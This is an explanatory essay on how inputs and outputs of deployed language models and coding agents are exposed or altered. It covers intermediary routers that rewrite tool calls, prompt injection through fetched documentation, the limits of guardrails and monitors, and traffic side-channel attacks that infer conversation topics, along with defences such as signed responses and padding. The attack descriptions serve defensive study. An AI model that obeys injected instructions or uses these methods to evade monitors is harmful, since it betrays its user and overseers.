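# How the inputs and outputs of deployed language models are exposed or altered, and what can protect them

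## The path of a prompt and its answer

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Most people use one through a web page or an application, which sends the prompt over the internet to a company's computers and receives the answer the same way. Browsers, gateways, resellers, hosting companies, caches and logs lie along that route, and most of them handle the text in readable form, called plaintext. Whoever controls one of these points can read, copy or change the text.

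Exposure happens when someone who should not see a prompt or response sees it or learns something about it. Tampering happens when someone changes a request or response after one party has produced it and before the other uses it. The input-output boundary consists of the points between the user and the model where either can occur. Privacy research has mostly dealt with the personal data that models memorise in training. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves a gap, because the systems that developers build around a model can also leak what users type into them.

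### A coding agent's request

Suppose a developer's build, the automated process that compiles and tests her program, stops with an error. She asks a coding agent to fix it. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results to the model. This agent collects the error message, some source files and a configuration file. The configuration file contains a cloud key that she never meant to send anywhere. The key is a string of characters that lets anyone who has it use her company's rented servers and storage.

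The model answers with a sentence of explanation and a tool call, which is structured output that a program treats as an instruction. Here the instruction is for the agent to install a missing package, a bundle of ready-made code from a public collection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same request to illustrate what an ordinary intermediary can read and rewrite: the instruction to fix the build, the install command, an API key and the text of the response.

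The intermediary is an API router, a service that takes a model request, forwards it to one of several providers and returns the answer. Such a service runs on gateway software, of which LiteLLM is a widely used example. The developer's employer might run LiteLLM in-house to keep its accounts and budgets in one place, and configure it to forward requests to a commercial router with lower prices. The commercial router then forwards them to an inference provider, the company that runs the model on its own machines. Many requests take a shorter route, but none of these stages is unusual.

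### On the way out

The prompt first exists in plaintext on the developer's laptop, and it may stay there longer than anywhere else. Agents commonly save sessions to disk so that the user can resume them, and the file lasts until someone deletes it. Other programs under the same user account, such as editor plug-ins, may be able to read it. When someone chats with a model in a web page instead, a browser extension with access to the page can read the conversation or alter what appears on the screen. A model by itself keeps nothing between calls, so the agent usually resends the earlier turns with each request. A key that entered the conversation at the first step is therefore sent again with every later request.

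The request leaves the laptop under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that web browsers use. According to Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current standard, TLS should let the client verify the server's identity, let only the endpoints see the data, and prevent anyone in between from altering the data undetected, even if an attacker has complete control of the network. The two sides first run a handshake, in which the server normally proves its identity with a certificate and both sides derive shared keys. They then split the traffic into records and protect each record with those keys.

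An endpoint is the client or the server of a single connection, and the developer's connection ends at her employer's gateway. The gateway decrypts the request, then encrypts it again under different keys and sends it to the commercial router over a second TLS connection. The router does the same over a third connection to the provider. Engineers say that TLS terminates at each of these machines. Although all three connections are secure, the cloud key is readable on both the gateway and the router. The agent can check the gateway's certificate, but it cannot check anything beyond the gateway.

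At the gateway, the employer's administrators and anyone who breaks into the software control the plaintext. At the commercial router, a company that the developer may never have heard of controls it. The router, as Xie and colleagues describe it, checks the caller's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the usage. The full exchange exists in plaintext inside the router for as long as the request lasts, and the operator can keep it for longer. The operator also decides which provider and model get the request and when a failure justifies a substitute. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), it controls the logs of those decisions too. Those logs are the only record a customer can consult to find out what the router did.

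In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that an operator with this access could change the instructions, choose another model, or edit the response. They also caution that a difference between what one side sent and what the other received does not prove abuse, because some changes are routine. A router may convert between two providers' formats, answer from a cache, or fall back on another model with the user's consent. When several intermediaries handle a request, the developer may notice a problem with the answer but be unable to tell which intermediary caused it.

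It is hard to say how many requests travel this way. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. Of the 25 relevant ones, all interactive agents or front ends, 23 let users enter their own credentials or a custom address for the model. The count doesn't show how many users do so. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) cite more than 240 million downloads of LiteLLM's packaged image, though automated systems download such images repeatedly.

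### Inside the provider

The last of the three TLS connections ends at the inference provider. Hosted services need the user's prompt verbatim, and *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) cites earlier work showing that these prompts may end up in persistent logs or leak indirectly through the surrounding system.

Several programs process a request before it reaches the model. One parses the incoming message. A chat template, a small script that ships with the model, then combines the list of messages and tool definitions into a single text. Anyone who can edit the template can add text to every prompt without the developer or the router seeing it. A tokeniser then cuts the combined text into fragments called tokens and replaces each with a number. Anyone with the tokeniser's vocabulary can turn these numbers back into words. The model uses the numbers to compute intermediate results for the conversation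 so far, which servers often save so they can answer the next request faster.

Copies of a prompt can stay in memory after the model has answered. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested this on software that people use to run models on their own computers, by putting a unique random marker into each prompt and searching the program's memory after the answer. The prompts were still recoverable because ordinary processing had left several plaintext copies in memory. Wiping the memory removed much of this residue, but not all of it. The paper also found that consumer applications built around the model could write prompts to disk in plaintext. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, one logged-in client could load another client's saved conversation state, and did so in all 200 trials. A commercial provider may well run software that protects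 prompts better, but its customers cannot check.

### On the way back

Providers usually stream the answer, sending it in small pieces as the model generates them. The router and the gateway decrypt each piece and encrypt it again, so they can read or alter it, as they could the request. Someone watching the network cannot read the pieces but can see their timing and size, because TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries. This kind of leak, through by-products of processing rather than access to the content, is called a side channel.

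On the laptop, the agent splits the response into two parts, which Luo and colleagues write as *r* = (*x*, *c*). The developer reads the text *x*, and the agent executes *c*, in this case the install command. The agent checks that *c* has a valid form before running it, but does not evaluate auth<sub>*S*</sub>(*c*), a test of whether the model *S* produced *c*. On a direct connection to the provider, the agent doesn't need this test because nobody sits between the two. If a router sits between them, the agent will run any well-formed command the router substitutes, just as it would have run the original. Cryptographic integrity between the client and the model would close this gap, but Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces it.

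Tampering is therefore more dangerous with agents. A reader misled by a changed *x* may still notice that the advice is odd, but a changed *c* runs without that check. Xie and colleagues observe that a tool call executed by a coding agent has the same authority as the developer, so a substituted package could read and change whatever the developer can. The damage may also go unnoticed. Luo and colleagues describe an altered patch that passes the project's public tests but introduces a vulnerability.

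An approval prompt lets a person review a tool call before it runs, but many developers switch it off. Fu and colleagues say that most users of coding agents run them in a mode that approves actions automatically. Liu and colleagues set up weakly configured decoys to see what traffic they would attract, and recorded 401 sessions that were already running in such a mode. Traffic that reaches a decoy is not a representative sample of developers' habits, so the number shows little more than that the practice exists on some scale.

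The agent then adds the output of the install command to the conversation and sends the next request, which includes the cloud key. By the time the build works, copies of the conversation may be in the agent's session file, the gateway's logs, the router's logs and the provider's records. Each operator decides how long to keep its own copies and could edit them, so anyone who later tries to reconstruct what happened may find copies missing or altered. Some providers promise zero data retention, meaning that they do not store prompts and responses after answering. This promise does not cover copies kept by a router in front of the provider.

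### Exposure, tampering and prompt injection

The router's operator could copy the cloud key, which is exposure, or swap the package name in the install command, which is tampering. As Wu and colleagues point out, a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers, so the developer notices nothing wrong. Tampering makes the answer that arrives differ from the one the provider sent, but the developer can't compare them because they receive only the altered one.

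Luo and colleagues point out that a developer who configures a router permits it to read her traffic, which it must do to forward requests, but not to alter what her agent executes. The software does not distinguish between the two permissions, so the router gets both. They argue that this is a flaw in the architecture, present even if no router exploits it, and that choosing routers more carefully does not remove it. Careful choice does make exploitation less likely, which may matter more to many users.

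The cloud key also needs different protection depending on where it is. TLS protects it in transit between two machines. During processing, the key is in the memory of the gateway, the router or the provider, where software ordinarily needs it in plaintext. Enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor, are meant to shield it there even from the machine's operator. When the key is stored in a log or a session file, disk encryption protects it from someone who steals the disk, but not from an operator who holds the decryption key. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that protecting data in one place does not protect it in another. For example, a server can wipe its memory while the application around it writes the same prompt to disk.

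Hostile content can also reach the model when no one on the route tampers with the traffic. Suppose the agent fetches the documentation of the missing package, and the documentation contains a sentence telling coding agents to install a different one. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model may treat that sentence as an instruction although its user never gave it. Fu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from router tampering by where the manipulation occurs. Prompt injection influences what the model produces, whereas a malicious router alters an answer that may have been harmless when the model produced it.

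Injection and tampering need different defences. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't stop a router from rewriting the answer afterwards. A signature by the provider would reveal the router's rewrite, but it would certify an injected tool call as genuine, because the model did produce it. A router can also combine the two attacks by tampering with the request to add an instruction, which then works like an injection.

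Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, turns this kind of observation into a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack at another. This seems too strong as practical guidance. A developer who has to approve each installation and recognises the wrong package name stops the attack whether it came from a document or from a router.

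### What the evidence can establish

A proof can establish what a given type of safeguard can or cannot enforce under stated assumptions, but not how often attacks happen. In a laboratory experiment, researchers control both ends of the exchange and show that an attack or a leak occurs under the conditions they set. The memory search by Ibrahim and colleagues is one such experiment. Each marker contained 122 random bits, and they checked beforehand that it was absent from where they would search, so any later match almost certainly came from their own prompt.

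Measurements of commercial services come closer to what customers encounter, but researchers have to work from outside. They can still firmly establish tampering that appears in the responses, as Liu and colleagues did when they caught nine of 428 routers injecting malicious code. Finding no tampering is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues note that an operator's behaviour may vary with the account, the prompt or whether it recognises a test, and that standalone requests can miss changes that only longer conversations, credentials or tool execution would trigger. Comparing answers also cannot reveal whether a service retains the traffic. To detect whether someone has read it, researchers plant fake credentials in the traffic and wait for someone to use them. Any use proves that someone read the credentials, but someone may have read them without using them.

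Incident reports establish that something went wrong in real use, at a particular company on a particular date. But the company is often the main source for what happened, and incidents that nobody noticed go unreported. Tests of defences show how a safeguard performed against the attacks its testers thought to try, but an attacker who has studied the safeguard may try others.

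## What theory says can be enforced

### Why the agent cannot spot a substitute

Xie and colleagues write that an agent cannot tell from outside whether a router returned the provider's exact response. Suppose the model tells the agent to install one package and the router changes the command to install another. The agent receives the same bytes it would have received if the model had chosen the second package and the router had passed the answer on unchanged. Any check on those bytes that rejects the forgery would therefore also reject the genuine answer.

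The agent can tell the two cases apart only if genuine answers contain something the router could not have made. A value computed with a secret key would work if the router lacks the key. The API key in the request cannot serve as this secret key because the router handles it. Checking a response's content may stop a dangerous command, but it cannot establish who wrote the response. Fu and colleagues note that two such checks, lists of permitted commands and reviews by a second model, rest on the assumption that the response came from the provider.

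A router can also hide its tampering. In an attack that Luo and colleagues built, the router edits the tool call and then has the same model reword the surrounding text to fit. They conclude that nobody can detect the tampering afterwards, but in their own measurements, a statistical test that compares a service's answers with the model's own flagged 54.2% of the reworded runs. A customer might therefore come to suspect a router after many answers, but the agent would already have run the install command.

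Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection. One of their examples closely resembles an API router. Gateways joined several local networks, and the system checked each packet for errors on every hop between them. Programmers assumed that these checks kept their files safe. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data within its own memory, where no check applied, and the swaps corrupted source files of an operating system.

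TLS has the same weakness. A plain checksum, computed by the sender and compared by the recipient, can detect changes made by a faulty gateway. But a dishonest router would recompute the checksum after its edit, so the check has to depend on a key.

### A signed response

Two standard tools are enough to build such a check. A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can verify.

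Suppose the agent puts a fresh random value *N* in its request *q*. The provider returns the response *r* along with a signed statement:

*m* = (*H*(*q*), *H*(*r*), *M*, *N*, *t*), σ = Sign<sub>*sk*</sub>(*m*)

Here *M* is the model's name, *t* is the time, and *sk* is the provider's private key. A small program on the developer's laptop verifies σ. It then hashes the request it sent and the response it received, and compares the results with the signed hashes. It also checks the model name, the random value and the time, and lets the agent act only if every check passes.

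| What the router does | What the program on the laptop finds |
|---|---|
| Replaces the package name in the install command | The response does not match *H*(*r*) |
| Adds an instruction to the request | The provider hashed the altered request, so *H*(*q*) does not match |
| Switches to the same provider's cheaper model | *M* names the cheaper model |
| Sends the request to another company | The signature fails under the expected public key |
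| Delivers yesterday's answer to an identical request | *N* and *t* are out of date |
| Removes the signature | No signature, which is suspicious only if the program expects one |
| Copies the cloud key | Nothing |

The program must therefore know in advance that the provider signs, and it must get the public key through a channel the router does not control. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching the key directly from the provider's website or shipping it with the verifying program. The random value also makes an honest router fail the check if it answers from a cache to save money, because a stored answer carries an old value.

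A signature does not stop the router from reading messages. Luo and colleagues offer a separate encryption layer that hides the message body and leaves only the routing fields readable. A signature also cannot force the router to deliver anything, although the developer will notice when answers stop coming. Selective delivery is harder to notice. Models often give different answers to the same request, so a router could submit it several times and pass on whichever signed answer suits its operator. The provider can prevent this by refusing to answer more than one request with the same random value.

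The developer must also trust the provider. Guan (2026), who proposes adding signatures to existing model APIs in *AEX*, points out that a malicious signer can sign anything. A signature proves only that the signer vouched for this request and this output, not which model weights ran or that the provider added no hidden instructions. The name *M* is thus only a claim that the provider can later be held to.

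### Streams and translations

A provider that streams its answer could sign every piece separately, but a hash chain needs only one signature. In Guan's design, the chain starts from a hash of the request, *h*<sub>0</sub>. Each piece *C<sub>i</sub>* then extends it:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *H*(*i*, *C<sub>i</sub>*))

The provider signs the last value. If the answer has 40 pieces and the router changes the package name in piece 12, the client computes a different *h*<sub>12</sub> and different values from there on, so its last value doesn't match the signed one. The client also detects a router that drops, adds or reorders pieces, or cuts the answer short.

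But the agent may run the install command as soon as piece 12 arrives. Xie and colleagues warn that a check at the end of the stream comes too late to prevent this. The agent could wait for the whole answer, but that would make it somewhat slower. Guan also lets the provider sign intermediate values, so an agent could hold each tool call only until the next signature arrives.

Translating between message formats causes more trouble. Suppose the developer's agent uses one company's format and the router forwards her request to another company's model. The router has to convert the request, then convert the answer back. This changes field names and structure, so the hashes no longer match, even if the router is honest and preserves the meaning. Merging or splitting the pieces of a stream breaks the chain in the same way.

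Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by signing less of the response. Their scheme, sign-c, signs a hash of the tool calls, in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. They tested it on new-api, a popular open-source router program, with a signing component in front of the model. It rejected every tampered response and no honest ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. They only tested for false alarms with certain kinds of reformatting, such as reordered fields and changed spacing. The signature doesn't cover the text that the developer reads, so a router could leave the install command alone and rewrite the explanation to persuade her to do something harmful herself.

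Guan signs the whole response and has intermediaries account for their changes. A router that converts an answer signs a receipt linking the hash of the original to the hash of the converted version. The client has to trust the router's receipts, and Guan notes that a receipt does not prove that a change was correct. A dishonest router could sign one for the swapped package. The receipt would give the developer evidence against the operator, but the agent would already have installed the package.

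For requests, Guan lets the client choose which fields the signature covers. One option covers a named list of fields and records which of them the client left empty. Without this record, a router could fill in a field that the developer never used, such as one that holds instructions to the model.

Agents had no such signatures to check in the spring of 2026. Liu and colleagues reported in April that no provider enforced integrity between client and model. They propose signed responses as the remedy, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog commentary on their study. *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026), a March blog post by the vendor Airia, reports that OpenAI did not sign its API responses. It also reports that Anthropic signed the blocks containing a model's extended thinking, but not its text or the tool calls that an agent executes. A provider may have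 started signing since then.

### The reference monitor

A valid signature shows that the install command came from the model, but running the command may still be a bad idea, so some component has to decide whether to allow it. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called such a component a reference monitor and set three conditions for it. It must check every access, the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

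An ordinary content filter does badly by this standard. It is a program, often itself a language model, that checks prompts and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If the developer's employer runs the filter on its gateway, the filter can check the install command but not what the package does once it is on the laptop, and the developer can avoid the filter altogether by pointing her agent at another address. If the provider runs the filter instead, the router can edit an answer after the filter has passed it.

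A filter that is itself a language model may catch a great deal of misuse, but it can't support a guarantee. Even if an attacker can't change the filter's code, the filter reads text the attacker wrote, and that text can sway its decision. Nobody can also check a model with billions of parameters completely, the way people can check a short list of banned phrases.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor that checks actions can do better, stopping every forbidden action and no permitted one. The proof requires a definite list of forbidden actions and a monitor that sees every action and can stop it in time. On the developer's laptop, such a monitor could block every connection to an address outside an approved list.

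The difficulty is building a monitor that sees everything. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report no successful attacks and no false alarms in their test scenarios, which included a series of financial transfers. But they assume that the agent can neither bypass the monitor nor alter its rules. These are two of Anderson's three conditions, and an engineer relying on the guarantee has to establish them separately.

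Even a perfect monitor of actions misses harm done through ordinary actions. For example, a coding agent normally saves files, so such a monitor would miss the harm when the agent saves a patch with a hidden vulnerability.

### Non-interference

Blocking forbidden addresses would not fully protect the cloud key either, because an agent could leak it one bit at a time by choosing between two permitted addresses. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a condition that rules this out. Under their definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

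To state this formally, let *w* be the sequence of all inputs to a system. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without the secret inputs, and let out(*w*) be everything an outside observer sees. The system satisfies non-interference if, for every *w*,

out(*w*) = out(purge(*w*))

For the developer, this means that replacing the cloud key with a different one should change nothing an outside observer can see. How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as visible. For example, Xie and colleagues use a weaker version for their enclave-based router AEGIS that lets the operator learn the length and timing of messages but not their content.

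The definition also works in reverse, protecting the agent's commands from untrusted text by requiring them to stay the same whatever the package documentation contains. This would prevent prompt injection completely, but it would also stop the agent from looking up the package name in the documentation, which may be why it opened the page. Useful systems therefore need exceptions, and someone has to decide which ones are safe.

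A monitor cannot enforce non-interference exactly by watching the agent work. Checking for it requires comparing what happens with one key to what would have happened with another, and the monitor sees only one of these. Information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity, avoids this problem by blocking actions that might depend on the key, including some that would have been harmless.

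### The NIST result on guardrails

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt (a prompt written to make a system break its policy). The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced it as a proof that a fixed set of guardrails is not universally robust against attackers who adapt.

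The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats every guardrail as a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev's main theorem assumes a system with unlimited computing power that takes prompts of any length. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a blocked prompt, for example by adding a question about the weather at the start and telling the model to ignore it.

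For any number *n*, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. Suppose a program searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of this statement. The program has a fixed length apart from the number *n*, which takes up about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. If it printed a prompt, it would be a program of fewer than *n* bits that outputs that prompt, and the statement the checker accepted would be false. So for large *n* the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is often true.

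Vassilev's inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, and has no bearing on whether a prompt is harmful or whether a filter would catch it. For example, the theorem applies to a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb", because that policy blocks infinitely many prompts, but a one-line filter catches all of them.

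The paper's informal argument, that language is ambiguous and attackers exploit this, supports its conclusion better than the formal one. Someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use may want history, theory or instructions for a theft, and rules written in advance will not settle every such case. This is a good reason to expect failures, but it does not formally prove that they must occur.

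Real models accept only prompts up to a certain length, so Vassilev gives a second theorem for them. It assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible adversarial prompts, and that the system has access to every program that outputs strings up to the maximum length. Part of the proof covers the case in which short programs can produce all the blocked prompts. In that case the statement about program length is false, so a checker's failure to prove it does not show a weakness in the checker.

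Amer and colleagues reach an apparently opposite result for systems with a length limit. If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so a perfect filter exists in principle because it could list them all. The same is true of prompts. In practice, nobody could compile that list. Vassilev observes that the Earth lacks the resources to test every string that fits into a modern model's input.

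Amer and colleagues show that, for a model that can output any string, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every output, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on specific phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run does not, because no algorithm can predict this for all programs. No filter could therefore correctly determine, for every possible package, whether its code would send the cloud key away. A monitor with full control of the laptop's connections could still stop the package from sending the key when it runs.

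These theorems don't show how often a filter will fail. A filter may make few mistakes in ordinary use, but that is little evidence of how well it will work against an attacker who searches for them. Vassilev adds that the proof gives attackers no method for finding prompts that work, and that new rules can block old attacks. He therefore recommends that defenders keep looking for new attacks and updating their policies. This is sound advice, even if the proof does not establish the need for it.

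The exact monitor that Amer and colleagues describe shows that Vassilev's result does not mean approval steps and safety interlocks must fail, although Vassilev counts them as guardrails. The argument does not apply to signature checks either. A short program can verify a signature without interpreting the prompt, so an attacker cannot forge one with clever wording.

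## Experiments that infer conversations from traffic, caches and encrypted reasoning

### Lengths on the network

TLS and enclaves hide the content of messages but not their length or timing. An internet provider, a government or whoever runs the wi-fi in a café can therefore log the size and arrival time of every encrypted record. In several laboratory experiments, researchers measured how much of a conversation such an observer could work out from those numbers.

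The ciphers in common use with TLS preserve the size of what they encrypt, apart from a fixed overhead. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

Providers stream their answers, often one token at a time, which makes the size of each token visible. If a provider sent its whole answer at once, the size would show little more than whether the answer was long or short. Suppose *C* is 120 bytes, including the formatting around each token, and the model answers a question about a persistent cough with "You should see a doctor". Most of the tokens include the space before the word.

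| Token | "You" | " should" | " see" | " a" | " doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Bytes on the network | 123 | 127 | 124 | 122 | 127 |

An observer can find *C* by asking the same service a few questions and comparing the answers with the traffic. Subtracting *C* leaves the sequence 3, 7, 4, 2, 7. "She bought him a guitar" gives the same sequence, so the observer can't tell from five numbers alone what the model wrote. But a long answer gives hundreds of numbers, and models phrase many answers predictably, so far fewer plausible texts fit.

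In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky trained a language model to infer AI assistants' responses from the sequence of token lengths. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and identified the topic of 55%. It recovers only the responses, but a response often reveals what the user asked.

Cloudflare, a network company that also runs models for customers, then added a field of random length to every token it streamed. The five records in the example above might now be 131, 129, 142, 125 and 138 bytes long, so subtracting 120 no longer gives the token lengths. The attack is also harder when a service puts several tokens into one record, because the record's size then shows only their combined length.

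Timing can also reveal information about a conversation, and random padding does not hide it. Many services speed up generation by having a small model predict several tokens ahead while the large model checks the predictions together, so predictable text arrives faster than surprising text. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr showed in 2024 that a network observer could use these differences in speed to tell some prompts apart. In the same year, Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie used total response time to estimate the number of tokens in an answer. This estimate can be enough to infer the target language of a translation, because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

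### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, had a narrower goal than Weiss and colleagues. They tried to infer only whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, which a government looking for dissidents might want to know. Their test topic was the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models then on sale. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two queries were identical and caching would not distort the timings.

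The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic and trained three types of classifier on the sequences of sizes and times. The first, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step. The third was built on BERT, a pretrained language model, with each size or time converted into an artificial word. The researchers kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training, so the classifiers had to recognise new wordings.

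Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when precision stays high across all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50% on their data.

The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but its results table does not support this.) Sizes mattered much more than times for most models. For Mistral Large, an LSTM scored 100.0% using only sizes and 64.3% using only times. The attack worked less well on Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84%, and on Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78%.

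Batching may partly explain Gemini's results, since Google sent roughly 18 to 56 tokens per record, but it doesn't account for all the differences between models. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about four tokens per record and still scored 99%, while one of the Nova models sent single tokens and scored 77.5%.

All the target questions had much the same answer, while the comparison questions ranged from rainbows to cell division. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the typical shape of a short legal answer. Money laundering would probably be harder to separate from related topics such as tax evasion or insider trading, which an observer would also encounter in real traffic.

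### One conversation in ten thousand

An AUPRC of 98% is hard to translate into practice, because half the conversations in the experiment were about the target topic. Suppose instead that an internet provider watches 10,001 conversations and only one is about money laundering. If the classifier has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other conversations, the expected numbers of correct and false alarms give

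precision ≈ *r* / (*r* + 10,000 *f*)

If one conversation in 10,000 is a target, a classifier that catches half the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations has a precision of 0.5 / 100.5, or about one correct alarm in 200 (0.5%). Reducing the false-positive rate *f* to 0.1% raises precision to 4.8%. Even at 0.01%, precision is only 33%.

McDonald and Bar Or made the same projection for each of the 28 models. For 17 of them, projected precision is 100% if the observer tries to catch only between 5 and 20% of the target conversations. If the observer tries to catch half, projected precision stays at 100% for eight of these models but drops to 10.5% for four others, including OpenAI's o1-mini.

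The gap between 100% and 10.5% precision is probably due to a single false alarm. The figures fit a test set with a fifth of the Quora questions, or about 2,343. One false alarm among 2,343 makes *f* about 0.043%, and at 50% recall the formula then gives 10.5%, compared with 100% if there are no false alarms. But a classifier that raises no false alarms on 2,343 questions could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about one in 780, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 20% recall, that rate would mean a precision of about 1.5%.

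So the experiment shows that the traffic carries a strong signal, but it cannot show that an observer looking for rare conversations would make no false accusations. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively, and note that an observer could watch the same person repeatedly. If false alarms were independent, only about one in 5.5 million pairs of conversations by an ordinary user would trigger two. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a tax lawyer who triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more.

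### Padding, batching and fake packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was easy to attack and hard to protect. They measured padding on live traffic from Microsoft's service and simulated the other two on traffic they recorded from OpenAI's.

| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data with every token |
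| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, less frequent pieces |
| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

These reductions are small, and no single defence removed the leak, but McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Base rates help explain how an attack can score well and still be impractical. In their main experiment, the attack on GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service scored 93.4% without padding, close to the padded score in the table. Its projected precision at 10% recall was 2.3%, or about 42 false alarms for every correct detection.

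The defences worked better on other models. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the services in the simulation. Fake packets reduced the score of the size-based attack on xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1%. A provider could go further and hide both sizes and gaps by sending records of equal size at a constant rate, but it would have to send a lot of useless data and delay some tokens.

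McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and collected all the results in their main experiment before providers deployed fixes. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several others declined to act or never replied.

### Recovering whole conversations

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that aims to recover both the user's prompt and the model's answer, even when the service pads or batches its traffic. To prepare, the attacker asks many questions in the same application the victim uses and stores each conversation with the traffic it produced.

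A classifier first predicts the topic from the victim's traffic. The attack then looks up stored conversations on that topic with similar traffic and gives them to a language model as examples. The model writes an answer that fits both the examples and the observed sizes. A second model predicts a prompt that could have led to this answer, and the attack repeats the process to improve the prediction.

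Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical and legal applications built on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They report recovering 65% of the responses and 80% of the prompts in the medical data, and 80% of the responses and 55% of the prompts in the legal data. These percentages combine similarity in characters, phrases and meaning, so they don't measure how much text was recovered word for word. They set a goal of at least 50% similarity in meaning and report an average success rate of 95%.

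The harm from such a reconstruction depends on which details it gets right. Two patients with chest pain may receive very similar answers, so a reconstruction could score well if it named the right complaint but the wrong medication. An employer who wants to know whether someone asked about chest pain would still learn that from it, but a blackmailer who needs the patient's exact words might not get them.

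The attacker also needs a lot of prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can identify the model and use the same application, and they collected 10,000 samples from each of the two datasets. Their example is a curious co-worker, who could easily gather such data. A stranger in a café could gather it for a public chatbot but not for a hospital's internal system.

Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying such applications and found full defences in only one. Small companies that build on another firm's model can rarely add padding, because doing so requires changing the format in which the model's answers arrive. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cloudflare padded all its traffic, while OpenAI padded its web chatbot but not its API, the interface through which programs call a model. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI added padding to streamed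 responses after their warning, so the survey's findings may predate that change.

### A real eavesdropper's difficulties

McDonald and Bar Or recorded each answer separately on a machine they controlled, so they knew which service had sent it and when it started and ended. A real observer would first have to separate the answer from everything else on the connection, and would also have to retrain the classifier whenever a new model changed the pattern of sizes. Network noise would probably reduce accuracy too.

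What an observer can learn also depends on where they intercept the traffic. An observer on the wi-fi between the developer's laptop and her employer's gateway can tell whose traffic it is. Between the gateway and the commercial router, an observer sees requests from the whole company and may not know which employee sent each one. If the gateway sends several requests over one connection at once, their streams may also mix.

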